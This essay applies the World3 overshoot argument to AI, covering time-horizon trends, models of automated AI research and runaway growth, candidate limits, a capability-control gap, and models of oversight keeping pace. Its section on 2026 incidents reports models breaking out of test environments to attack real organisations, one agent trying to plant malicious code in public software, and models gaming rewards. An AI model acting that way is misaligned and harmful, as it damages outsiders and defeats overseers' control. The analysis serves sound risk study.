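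Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also don't represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For those systems, tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means the doubling time can stay constant while the rate at which models improve changes.

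METR also says in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is a shortage of long tasks. When Cotra of METR wrote in March 2026, the newest model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test. METR has since added longer tasks. Work that a computer cannot mark is harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results show that models lag in judgment, but Kinniment and colleagues find that they are improving on hard-to-score tasks.

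Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the lag is large in practice. Naam compared benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their models' work inside the two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was widening. The estimates were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, so the conversion may account for some of the gap. Even so, a widening gap means that useful capability at these companies is still growing, but more slowly than in the extrapolated charts. The longer doubling time would make the overshoot smaller.

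### When AI does the research

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates the rate of progress to the number of researchers and to how much they have already discovered. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it to ask what would happen if AI took over AI research. In the notation of Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a mathematical study that builds on their work, the function is:

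dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, E is effective research labour, and dA/dt is the absolute rate at which A rises. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ, which determines the doubling time.

Chan and colleagues' central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With a fixed workforce, each doubling of software quality would then halve the growth rate, because the easy ideas are gone. To keep growth steady, a developer would have to enlarge the workforce by about 65 percent for every doubling. Taken alone, a λ of 1.40 looks high, because it implies that doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, even though Chan and colleagues expect researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. Whether growth accelerates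 depends only on the ratio λ/β, which they call r.

Under full automation the workforce consists of AI systems, and better software lets the same chips run more of them or run them faster, so in the model E is proportional to A. The growth rate is therefore proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39 with the central estimates. Each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31 percent, so the next doubling takes 24 percent less time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2.0, and infinitely many doublings fit into 19 months. Chan and colleagues treat this infinity as the point where the model breaks down, not as a forecast.

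Progress accelerates only if λ exceeds β, so that r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, the growing workforce just offsets the growing difficulty and growth is exponential. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The evidence on r is historical data from three subfields of AI research, which give central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that at those values, with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

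There could well be other bottlenecks. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, a runaway based on software alone is impossible. Chan and colleagues consider the data too thin to decide this. Some tasks may resist automation, and a training run can take three months or more regardless of the researcher's ability. Li and colleagues prove that in their version of the model, any fixed deployment delay prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, although it remains faster than exponential. They also show that if progress came in random breakthroughs that each doubled software quality, growth would still become infinite after 19 months on average, but the timing would be uncertain, with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of about 10 to 32 months.

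Human population once grew faster than exponentially too. Meadows and colleagues noted in 1972 that its doubling time had fallen from nearly 250 years in 1650 to 33 years in 1970. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had fitted a curve to two thousand years of population data, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead been slowing for half a century. As Genewein and colleagues note, friction usually bends curves like this into an S shape long before they reach infinity, but nobody knows when that would happen in AI research.

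Faster-than-exponential growth would make overshoot worse, because a fixed delay would cover more and more doublings. In the 4.5-month example, software quality grows about 13-fold in the first 12 months, compared with about sixfold if the doubling time stayed constant. From month 6 to month 18, it grows about 700-fold. The model is close to breaking down by then, so that figure doesn't indicate how large real growth would be. But institutions that take a year to respond would fall further behind each year, even if their response time stayed the same.

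### Whether the research loop has closed

No developer has reached the full automation that this calculation assumes, and Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from AI research assistance are still too small to cause a runaway. But automation is advancing quickly. They cite figures from the AI developer Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Li and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers. By mid-August, OpenAI was running its coding agents for 3.1 workdays per human workday, but this is a measure of activity, from which we can't infer effective research labour or r.

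Google DeepMind's accounts of its progress appear to conflict. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant speed-up in the lab's AI progress. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, and Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini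 releases* (2026).

Both statements can be true. In the idea production function, steady growth requires an expanding workforce because ideas keep getting harder to find. If AI supplies much of that expansion, it is a major factor in progress even though the growth rate doesn't change. Without AI, progress might have slowed. An executive's remark in an interview is also weaker evidence than a measured index, and it doesn't establish that growth is accelerating.

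Anthropic is the stronger case for acceleration. METR had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the difference. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

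A doubled pace could be a one-time increase or the start of a runaway. Good research tools would raise the growth rate once, and it would then fall as new ideas became harder to find. A self-sustaining loop would raise the rate repeatedly with no new source of labour or money. The published evidence supports the claim that AI is speeding up research at one leading developer, but leaves open whether that speed-up will sustain itself. Growth is already fast without a runaway, so the first premise of the overshoot argument, that capability grows fast, holds either way, though a runaway would make the growth much more dangerous.

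### How well growth in AI matches growth in World3

Growth is the part of the overshoot pattern with the best counterpart in AI. AI does have feedback loops, and even the slowest-growing AI measure doubles about 25 times as fast as world industrial output did in the twentieth century. However, growth rates differ considerably between the AI measures.

| What grows | Doubling time | Growth during a 12-month delay |
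|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon, mostly on software tasks | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| Capacity to run AI agents, all chips sold to date | 5.5 months | 4.6 times |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 9 months | 2.5 times |
| World industrial output, 1930 to 2000 | 19 years | 1.04 times |

Someone who measures capability by the time horizon would therefore predict an overshoot four times as large as someone who measures it by chip sales, given the same delay and fixed limit. Industrial output in World3 doesn't have this ambiguity because it is a physical flow. If it doubles and technology stays the same, demand for mined resources doubles too. Capability is an index that researchers assemble from proxies, and it doesn't draw on any stock.

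Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can settle whether AI is improving exponentially. That would require a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. For example, the time horizon doubles at regular intervals and Google DeepMind's index rises at a steady rate, but both could describe the same progress, because the logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line. Similarly, METR found that progress at Anthropic is twice as fast in ECI points, but this means twice as much improvement only if a point represents the same improvement at the top of the scale as lower down. Genewein and colleagues accept that exponential growth in effective compute might produce linear or exponential growth in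 capability, or something in between.

Growth in a model's time horizon doesn't directly measure growth in danger. Suppose the easiest way to cause some disaster is a project that would take an expert 30 hours. A model whose horizon doubles from two hours to four is still unlikely to manage it, while one whose horizon doubles from 20 hours to 40 has passed the 30-hour mark. The 50 percent success rate in METR's definition may also be the wrong one for judging danger. An attacker who can try a thousand times needs only an occasional success, so the danger may arrive well before the horizon reaches 30 hours. An operator who hands a power grid over to an AI system needs it to work almost every time, and a 30-hour horizon may be far too short for that.

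## What the limit would be

Fast growth does no harm until it passes some limit. In World3 the limits are physical: land, ore, and the capacity of air, water and soil to absorb waste. AI capability has no obvious limit of this kind. At least four things could serve as the limit, and the overshoot argument means something different for each.

### Sources and sinks

Meadows and colleagues distinguish physical limits on sources, which supply materials and energy, from limits on sinks, which absorb waste. Farmland, forests and ore deposits are sources, and the atmosphere is a sink for carbon dioxide. Fossil fuels face both kinds of limit, since the deposits are finite and the planet can absorb only so much of the waste from burning them. For sinks and renewable sources, the limit is the rate at which people can discharge waste or withdraw resources without doing damage.

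People can exceed that rate for a long time if they have a stock to draw on. Farmers in Kansas overdraw the Ogallala aquifer by 12 cubic kilometres a year. They could keep pumping after they overtook the natural refill because the aquifer still held plenty of water, but by the early 2000s depletion had taken 2.46 million acres out of cultivation.

Costs rise well before a source runs out. As farmers in World3 bring more land into use, the remaining land is drier, steeper or has thinner soil, and developing it costs disproportionately more. As with ore in the standard run, this leaves less capital for growth. In one scenario, the world has cleaner industry, higher-yielding farms and protected soils, and it needs less mineral material. Industrial output still starts to fall around 2040, because protecting people from hunger, pollution and shortages leaves too little capital for growth.

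Growth can exceed a limit in World3, exceeding it does harm, and the rising costs slow growth even if nobody understands why. The table compares the four candidates for an AI limit on these points.

| Limit | Can growth pass it? | What happens past it | Does it slow growth unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World3's sources and sinks | Yes, by running down a stock or letting waste build up | Shortages, lower harvests, shorter lives | Yes, through rising costs and deaths |
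| Energy, chips and materials | Hardly | Not applicable | Yes, almost at once |
| A fixed level of uncontrollable capability | Yes | Possibly permanent loss of control | No |
| Society's capacity to absorb change | Yes, while a backlog builds up | Disruption | Weakly |
| Safety capacity | Yes | Accidents, misuse, loss of control | Mostly not |

### Energy, chips and materials

The resources that AI consumes look most like World3's limits. In *Limits to AI Growth*, Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025) use system dynamics to study these resources and AI's growth from technical, economic, ecological and social perspectives. In their diagram of the industry, six reinforcing loops drive growth, including the one between investment and better models. Only one balancing loop holds growth back, through limits on the technical capacity to keep enlarging models.

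Bhardwaj and colleagues find that the industry faces three limits: diminishing returns, a shortage of training data and a shortage of energy. On energy, they cite a forecast that training runs in 2030 will be 5,000 times as large as the one for Llama 3.1, a large model that Meta released in 2024, but only 24 times as power-efficient. A 2030 run would therefore need about 200 times as much power. The Llama run drew about 27 megawatts, so a 2030 run would draw more than 5 gigawatts, and the electricity supply may not grow fast enough to provide it.

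A developer can't run a data centre on electricity the grid doesn't deliver, or train a model on chips that haven't been made. Computing power has no stored reserve to overdraw. When the supply of electricity or chips stops growing, AI development slows with it, much as growth slows in the logistic equation without a delay. Anyone who expects energy or chips to run short is therefore predicting that capability will level off, which contradicts the first premise of the overshoot argument. A shortage might even prevent a catastrophe if it came before capability outgrew the means of controlling it.

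Investment is a partial exception, because investors build ahead of demand and can build too much. Bhardwaj and colleagues mention comparisons with the dot-com boom, when overproduction without genuine demand led to a crash. A similar crash would be an overshoot of the AI industry, but it would slow progress in AI capabilities, so it is separate from the argument about catastrophe.

Bhardwaj and colleagues warn of overshoot and collapse. In their diagram, it differs from ordinary limited growth by one extra arrow, which shows the system's activity eroding its carrying capacity. They apply the pattern to training data, because AI-generated text spreads across the internet and spoils the material that later models learn from. They also apply it to ecosystems, which data centres damage through carbon emissions and water use. The ecological case is essentially the argument of *The Limits to Growth*,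 with AI as one more industry. Neither case involves AI systems that people fail to control. The data shortage hasn't slowed capability so far, since METR's time horizons have doubled faster in 2026 than in the years before the paper.

### A level past which nobody can control AI

The limit might instead be a fixed point on the capability scale, above which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Pessimists who reason directly from superintelligence to disaster seem to have something like this in mind.

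Growth could pass the point of no control, and nothing about approaching that point would slow it down. Mining slows as a mine empties because the remaining ore is more expensive to extract. But an AI system just below the point of no control would be more useful than any before it, so developers would have a strong commercial reason to continue. This is the irreversible case, in which a small overshoot would be as permanent as a large one.

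It is also doubtful that a single such level exists. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the same model can be manageable with restricted permissions and dangerous when connected to critical infrastructure. They add that even systems far short of general human ability can be hard to control if an operator deploys them widely enough. The level at which control fails therefore depends on what people let a system do and how well they watch it.

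Developers set their own thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a critical threshold for cybersecurity. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that in August 2026 the company determined that its Astra system may have reached that threshold. OpenAI paused some training and began to rewrite the framework. The rewrite may well be an improvement, but it shows that this kind of limit is a judgment that a company can revise in either direction, unlike a physical limit such as the amount of copper in the ground.

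### Society's capacity to absorb change

The third candidate is the rate at which schools, courts, employers and families can adjust to new technology. This limit resembles a sink, because if AI changes work and public information faster than they can adjust, unsolved problems pile up like a pollutant. Growth can pass this limit because companies can keep releasing products while the problems accumulate.

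The brake on growth is weak, however. In the diagram by Bhardwaj and colleagues, social and environmental harms don't feed back into the growth loop, because no accountability mechanism makes the industry bear them. The researchers also describe growing resistance from residents who oppose data centres, workers who protest against their employers' projects and content moderators who go to court. If such campaigns succeed, they raise the cost of growth, but only after people have noticed the harm, traced it to AI and organised.

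This limit also applies more to the speed of change than to the level of capability. If capability stopped rising tomorrow, businesses would keep adopting existing systems for some years, but fewer new problems would arise and institutions could work through the backlog. Exceeding the limit would therefore mean a difficult transition, but not a lasting collapse unless something else happened, such as damage to the institutions themselves. There is also more than one sink, since a country might retrain displaced workers easily and still have no good answer to forged evidence in court.

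### Safety capacity and the capability-control gap

Safety capacity is the limit that best fits the overshoot argument. AI capability can exceed it, and this can cause the kind of harm that people who warn of AI catastrophe worry about. But people can raise this limit, unlike the size of an ore deposit.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the comparison as a capability-control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

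C_AI is the consequential capability of AI systems at time t. C_control is close to safety capacity, but it covers only prevention; recovery after a catastrophe is treated separately. If capability rises faster than control, the gap between them widens.

They caution that neither capability nor control has an agreed measure, and that putting two unrelated indices on a scale from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. Suppose a researcher scores capability at 10 one year and 20 the next, and control at 8 and then 12. The gap, capability minus control, widens from 2 to 8. If a second researcher measures control in units a third as large, the same safeguards score 24 and 36, and the gap goes from −14 to −16. Control now appears to be ahead by a growing margin, although only the units have changed.

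Dividing capability by control solves part of the problem. The ratio rises by a third in both versions, so changing the units doesn't affect whether control is falling behind. But the ratio is above 1 in the first version and below 1 in the second, so it can't show whether capability has passed the ceiling. Even the trend depends on which measure of capability the researcher chooses.

Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against reading too much into the direction of the gap, because safeguards may have started with a comfortable margin that a widening gap hasn't used up, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. They use G_crit for the point at which control becomes inadequate, but call it hypothetical and give it no value. Anyone who argues from the gap to overshoot needs that value, or at least a reason to think capability is near it. Evidence that safety research grows more slowly than capability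 doesn't provide either.

They say the subtraction is meaningful only if capability is measured by the demands it places on particular safeguards. This is possible in narrow cases. Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks in artificial environments. If an environment has a flaw, the model may learn to cheat. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Demand and capacity can both be measured here in environments per month, and demand had exceeded capacity. In April the company froze changes to its environments for about a month, during which it flagged problems in more than 10 percent of those in use.

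The same account shows why Sienicki and Sienicki prefer separate requirements for each kind of failure to one overall score. In the spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy because it had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. The move would probably have raised any overall measure of the company's safety capacity. But this work did not cover tests run by outside partners, where most of the incidents the company disclosed that summer happened.

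### The incidents of 2026

In World3, passing a limit produces stresses that slow growth. The closest AI counterpart so far is a series of incidents in which models under test entered real systems unrelated to the test. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

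In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models during cybersecurity exercises, with the usual safeguards switched off. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they attacked real organisations while trying to complete their tasks. Anthropic had at first blamed the incidents mainly on operational mistakes, but now concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real.

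The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in late July, though it had given the models internet access on purpose. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. In October, its researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported on simulated versions of the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that Mythos 5, the Claude model behind most of the incident, often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

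Some of this evidence suggests that capability has outgrown safety capacity. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, goes further and states that progress in capability has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk.

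Other evidence suggests a smaller problem. Proper isolation from the internet would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, and UK AISI stopped its test runs within an hour of the first alert. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how well this simulation predicts real behaviour. On balance, the incidents show gaps in particular safeguards, some of which developers could close within weeks. They don't establish that AI as a whole has passed its limit.

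### What developers did next

The incidents slowed some work. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August. UK AISI stopped its riskiest cybersecurity tests and resumed most testing around the start of October (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). These pauses also interrupted safety work, because the tests are meant to find dangers.

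OpenAI slowed down more visibly. On 18 August it announced that it was reducing the pace of model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face*, quotes the company's announcement that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks and then restarted many lower-risk runs, while its largest planned run remained on hold.

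This looks like the diversion of capital in World3, where an economy near its limits spends more on coping and less on growing. But in World3 the diversion increases as the limits tighten, and the economy can't stop it. Anthropic set conditions for its reassigned teams to return to their normal work, and most teams had met them by early summer. The pauses were also short compared with the time capability takes to double. If it doubles every 3.6 months, a complete two-week halt leaves it less than 10% below where it would otherwise have been.

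The harm may not have caused the slowdown. OpenAI's representatives told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct response to the Hugging Face incident, and that Astra's expected cyber abilities and the general pace of progress were part of the reason. If so, the company was responding partly to a forecast. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but they had not been enough to prompt a slowdown.

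### A brake that people have to apply

A World3 limit slows growth whether or not anyone notices it. As ore gets poorer, mining takes more capital, so the economy slows even if its leaders have never heard of resource depletion. The main difference in the AI case is that a shortfall in safety capacity slows development only if people choose to slow it, because the same chips will train the next model just as quickly if nobody has worked out how to control the last one.

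One partial exception is that a model that cheats is often a worse product, so developers have a commercial reason to fix it. In February 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of training on one model after it had begun to game its rewards. But this commercial pressure works only where unsafe behaviour also makes a model less useful. Sometimes unsafe behaviour raises a model's score, which has no parallel in World3, where pollution never improves the harvest. OpenAI's investigation found that its training had in some cases rewarded models for using unintended methods, including exploiting parts of their environment when their proper tools didn't work.

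The harm may also fall on people other than the developer. World3 treats the world as one economy, so the economy that pollutes also suffers the lost harvests. In the 2026 incidents, the models attacked outside companies and people who maintain public software. Harm to outsiders slows a developer only if customers, courts, regulators or its own staff force it to slow down. AISI, the British government's main testing body, can't do this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill.

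This makes the overshoot argument stronger in one respect. In World3, shortages eventually stop growth. If AI capability passes safety capacity, the overshoot can keep growing until people act, or until a shortage of chips or energy, or a large enough disaster, stops AI development. But this dependence on people's actions also weakens the claim that catastrophe is the default. A society can't decide to have more ore, but developers can decide to slow down or add safeguards before any harm occurs, as Anthropic did in the spring. Whether AI overshoots therefore depends more on how people behave as capability approaches the ceiling than on where the ceiling is.

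## Whether safety capacity can grow as fast as capability

Developers nearing the ceiling can slow down or try to raise it. Safety capacity may rise along with capability, because the AI systems that speed up capability research can also do safety research, and because a society that AI makes richer can afford more safety. Models of both effects give very different results, mostly because their assumptions about how hard safety is to produce differ.

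### A race between two kinds of research

Li and colleagues extend their model of automated AI research to include oversight, by which they mean alignment, control and monitoring. AI systems do all the work. A fixed share θ of them works on oversight and the rest on capability, and each kind of research has its own idea production function. Leaving out constants, the equations are:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × ((1−θ)A)^λ

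dS/dt = S^(1−βₛ) × (θA)^λₛ

A is capability, which also sets the size of the AI workforce, and S is oversight. As before, λ is the returns to extra labour and β is the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. λₛ and βₛ are the same quantities for oversight research. Li and colleagues assume that λ is greater than β, so growth in capability keeps accelerating.

They prove that the ratio of oversight to capability, S/A, then depends on how λₛ − βₛ compares with λ − β:

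- If λₛ − βₛ is smaller, the ratio falls to zero.
- If λₛ − βₛ is larger, the ratio grows without bound.
- If the two are equal, the ratio settles at a value that depends on θ.

So the share of labour that goes to oversight determines the long-run outcome only when the two differences are exactly equal; otherwise the exponents determine it. Near the runaway, oversight grows in proportion to capability raised to the power (λₛ − λ + β)/βₛ. If that power is below 1, a larger share multiplies oversight by a constant, but the ratio of capability to oversight still grows without limit.

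The table uses the central estimates for capability research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The values for oversight are invented.

| λₛ | βₛ | Oversight grows like | Late change in S/A for each tenfold rise in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 1.01 | A^1.2 | Rises 58% |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | A | None |
| 1.20 | 1.01 | A^0.8 | Falls 37% |
| 1.00 | 1.50 | A^0.4 | Falls 74% |
| 0.30 | 1.01 | Stops at a finite level | Falls 90% |

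We would expect exact equality, unlikely as it sounds, if oversight research were ordinary AI research with a different goal. If the two fields are alike in every other way too, the ratio settles at (θ/(1−θ))^1.39. An even split gives a ratio of 1, and a safety share of 6 percent gives about 0.02. Anthropic estimated that safety work used roughly 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

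The share also matters a great deal before the long run. In the third row of the table, where oversight eventually falls behind, suppose capability (A) and oversight (S) both start at 1. By the time capability has grown a thousandfold, oversight has grown 13-fold with a 6 percent share and about 125-fold with a 30 percent share. With the larger share, capability would have to grow almost another 90,000-fold before S/A fell to the level already reached with the smaller share, and some other limit would probably stop the growth first.

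Assigning a fixed share of the AI workforce to safety also delays runaway capability growth. If the runaway would come in 19 months with the whole workforce working on capability, diverting half of the workforce to safety postpones it to about 50 months.

### Diverting enough labour to prevent a runaway

To prevent the runaway altogether, developers would have to divert a growing share of AI labour from capability research to other work, such as safety research. Each doubling of capability doubles the AI workforce, but maintaining exponential growth requires only about 65 percent more capability researchers. Li and colleagues calculate that the diverted share would have to reach 47 percent at ten times today's capability and 85 percent at a thousand times.

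Even then, oversight may fall behind. In an example that Li and colleagues construct, λ = 2, β = 1, and the share of labour left for capability research is 1/√A. Capability research then has √A workers, so dA/dt = (√A)² = A, and capability grows exponentially. The other A − √A workers do oversight research, where λₛ = 1 and βₛ = 2, so dS/dt = (A − √A)/S. If A and S both start at 1, then S² = 2(√A − 1)² + 1, so when A is large, S grows only roughly in proportion to √A.

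| Capability (A) | Share of labour on oversight | Oversight (S) | S/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 90% | 12.8 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 140 | 0.014 |

Oversight falls behind even with 99 percent of the labour, because the example treats it as a much harder field. Doubling the pace of oversight research takes twice as many workers, while doubling the pace of capability research takes only 41 percent more. The difficulty of finding new ideas also rises much faster in oversight. If oversight had the same exponents as capability research, S would be about 3,770 when A reached 100, instead of 12.8.

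Diverting labour to oversight makes it easier for oversight to keep pace with capability. Once capability grows exponentially and nearly all the labour goes to oversight, S grows like A^(λₛ/βₛ) in the equations, so oversight keeps pace as long as λₛ is at least as large as βₛ. During a runaway with the central estimates, λₛ has to exceed βₛ by 0.39. In a field with λₛ = 1.20 and βₛ = 1.01, oversight would grow more slowly than capability during a runaway but faster after enough diversion.

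However, the ratio depends on how oversight is measured. Capability has a fairly natural unit in this model, since twice the software quality means twice as many AI workers on the same chips. Oversight has no such unit, so a researcher could just as well measure it by S². In the example above, S²/A settles at 2, so oversight now seems to keep pace, although nothing about the AI systems or their overseers has changed. The capability-control gap has a similar measurement problem, but this one is worse because even the trend depends on the choice of scale. Only the result in the last row of the first table, where oversight stops growing altogether, holds on any scale.

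Li and colleagues say that using S/A to measure whether oversight is adequate is a modelling assumption. They also warn that their theorem doesn't show fixed safety spending to be useless, since such spending can change how much time people have to intervene and when capability crosses a dangerous threshold. They recommend measuring the exponents of oversight research as well as its budget.

### When richer societies buy more safety

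Economists approach the question through what people are willing to pay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, trace the idea of slowing technology for the sake of survival back to *The Limits to Growth*, and see it again in recent calls to pause AI. They argue that slowing down is usually a mistake. In their main model, the chance of an existential catastrophe per year is

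δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume, and δ̄ is a constant. Society consumes a fraction x of A and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning risky production. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the risk, and β measures how strongly these sacrifices reduce it.

In the simulation, α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people still consume the same fraction of what they could, the risk doubles. Society can cancel the increase by cutting that fraction to 71 percent of its previous level, and people still consume 41 percent more than before. This works because β is greater than α. If β were smaller than α, society could hold risk constant only by letting consumption fall towards zero as technology advanced.

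When a planner weighs consumption against survival, risk first rises and later falls, following a "Kuznets curve". Early on, people are poor and the risk is small, so they adopt every new technology. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. In the simulation, the risk is about 0.1 percent a year today, peaks around the middle of this century and then declines, which gives about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. The planner foresees and accepts the rise in risk, so it isn't overshoot.

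With these parameters, risk eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Technology grows by 2 percent a year, but consumption eventually grows by only 0.8 percent, because society gives up a growing share of its potential consumption for safety. Survival also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to people. If it loses value too slowly, even the best policy leaves enough risk each year to make catastrophe certain in the end.

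In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, too, whether safety can keep up depends on the exponents. They choose β greater than α because survival would otherwise be impossible, so we can't use the model to learn whether this is true of AI. In an earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the scale of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

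The 2024 paper also includes a case close to the overshoot argument. Suppose the yearly risk is A/(1 + t)². The denominator represents safety measures that improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. If A grows more slowly than (1 + t), the total risk over all time is finite and civilisation may survive. If technology speeds up so that A grows faster than (1 + t), catastrophe becomes certain. In the main model, faster growth is safe only because safety policy responds to it immediately.

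Risk may also come from the speed of change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that, without a policy response, faster development raises total risk if introducing several technologies at once is more dangerous than introducing them one by one. A good policy response makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero and may well be high. They don't find that faster is always safer, and doubling times of a few months are far outside the 2 percent growth in their 2024 simulation.

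### What safety costs and how well it works

In Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, society can choose how long to use AI but can't spend money to make it safer. In the main example, each year of use raises consumption by about 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption (the growth rate divided by the risk). In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption.

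The time it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If they tire slowly, society should use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a more typical assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the chance of extinction is 4 percent. In a related calculation, a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent is acceptable, or up to 29 percent if AI also halves ordinary death rates. Jones notes that the model leaves out investment in safety, and that such investment might make it best to wait until the risk is lower.

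Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, adds this investment and assumes a baseline 1 percent risk of extinction over the next decade. It also assumes that half of this risk cannot be removed at any price, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, even if people care only about their own lives. By comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic.

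Yet this budget only lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, the best budget is 7.2 percent of GDP and the remaining risk is 0.93 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, Jones found that the best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was very small or the spending accomplished too little. A society can therefore be willing to spend a great deal on safety while its safety capacity hardly improves.

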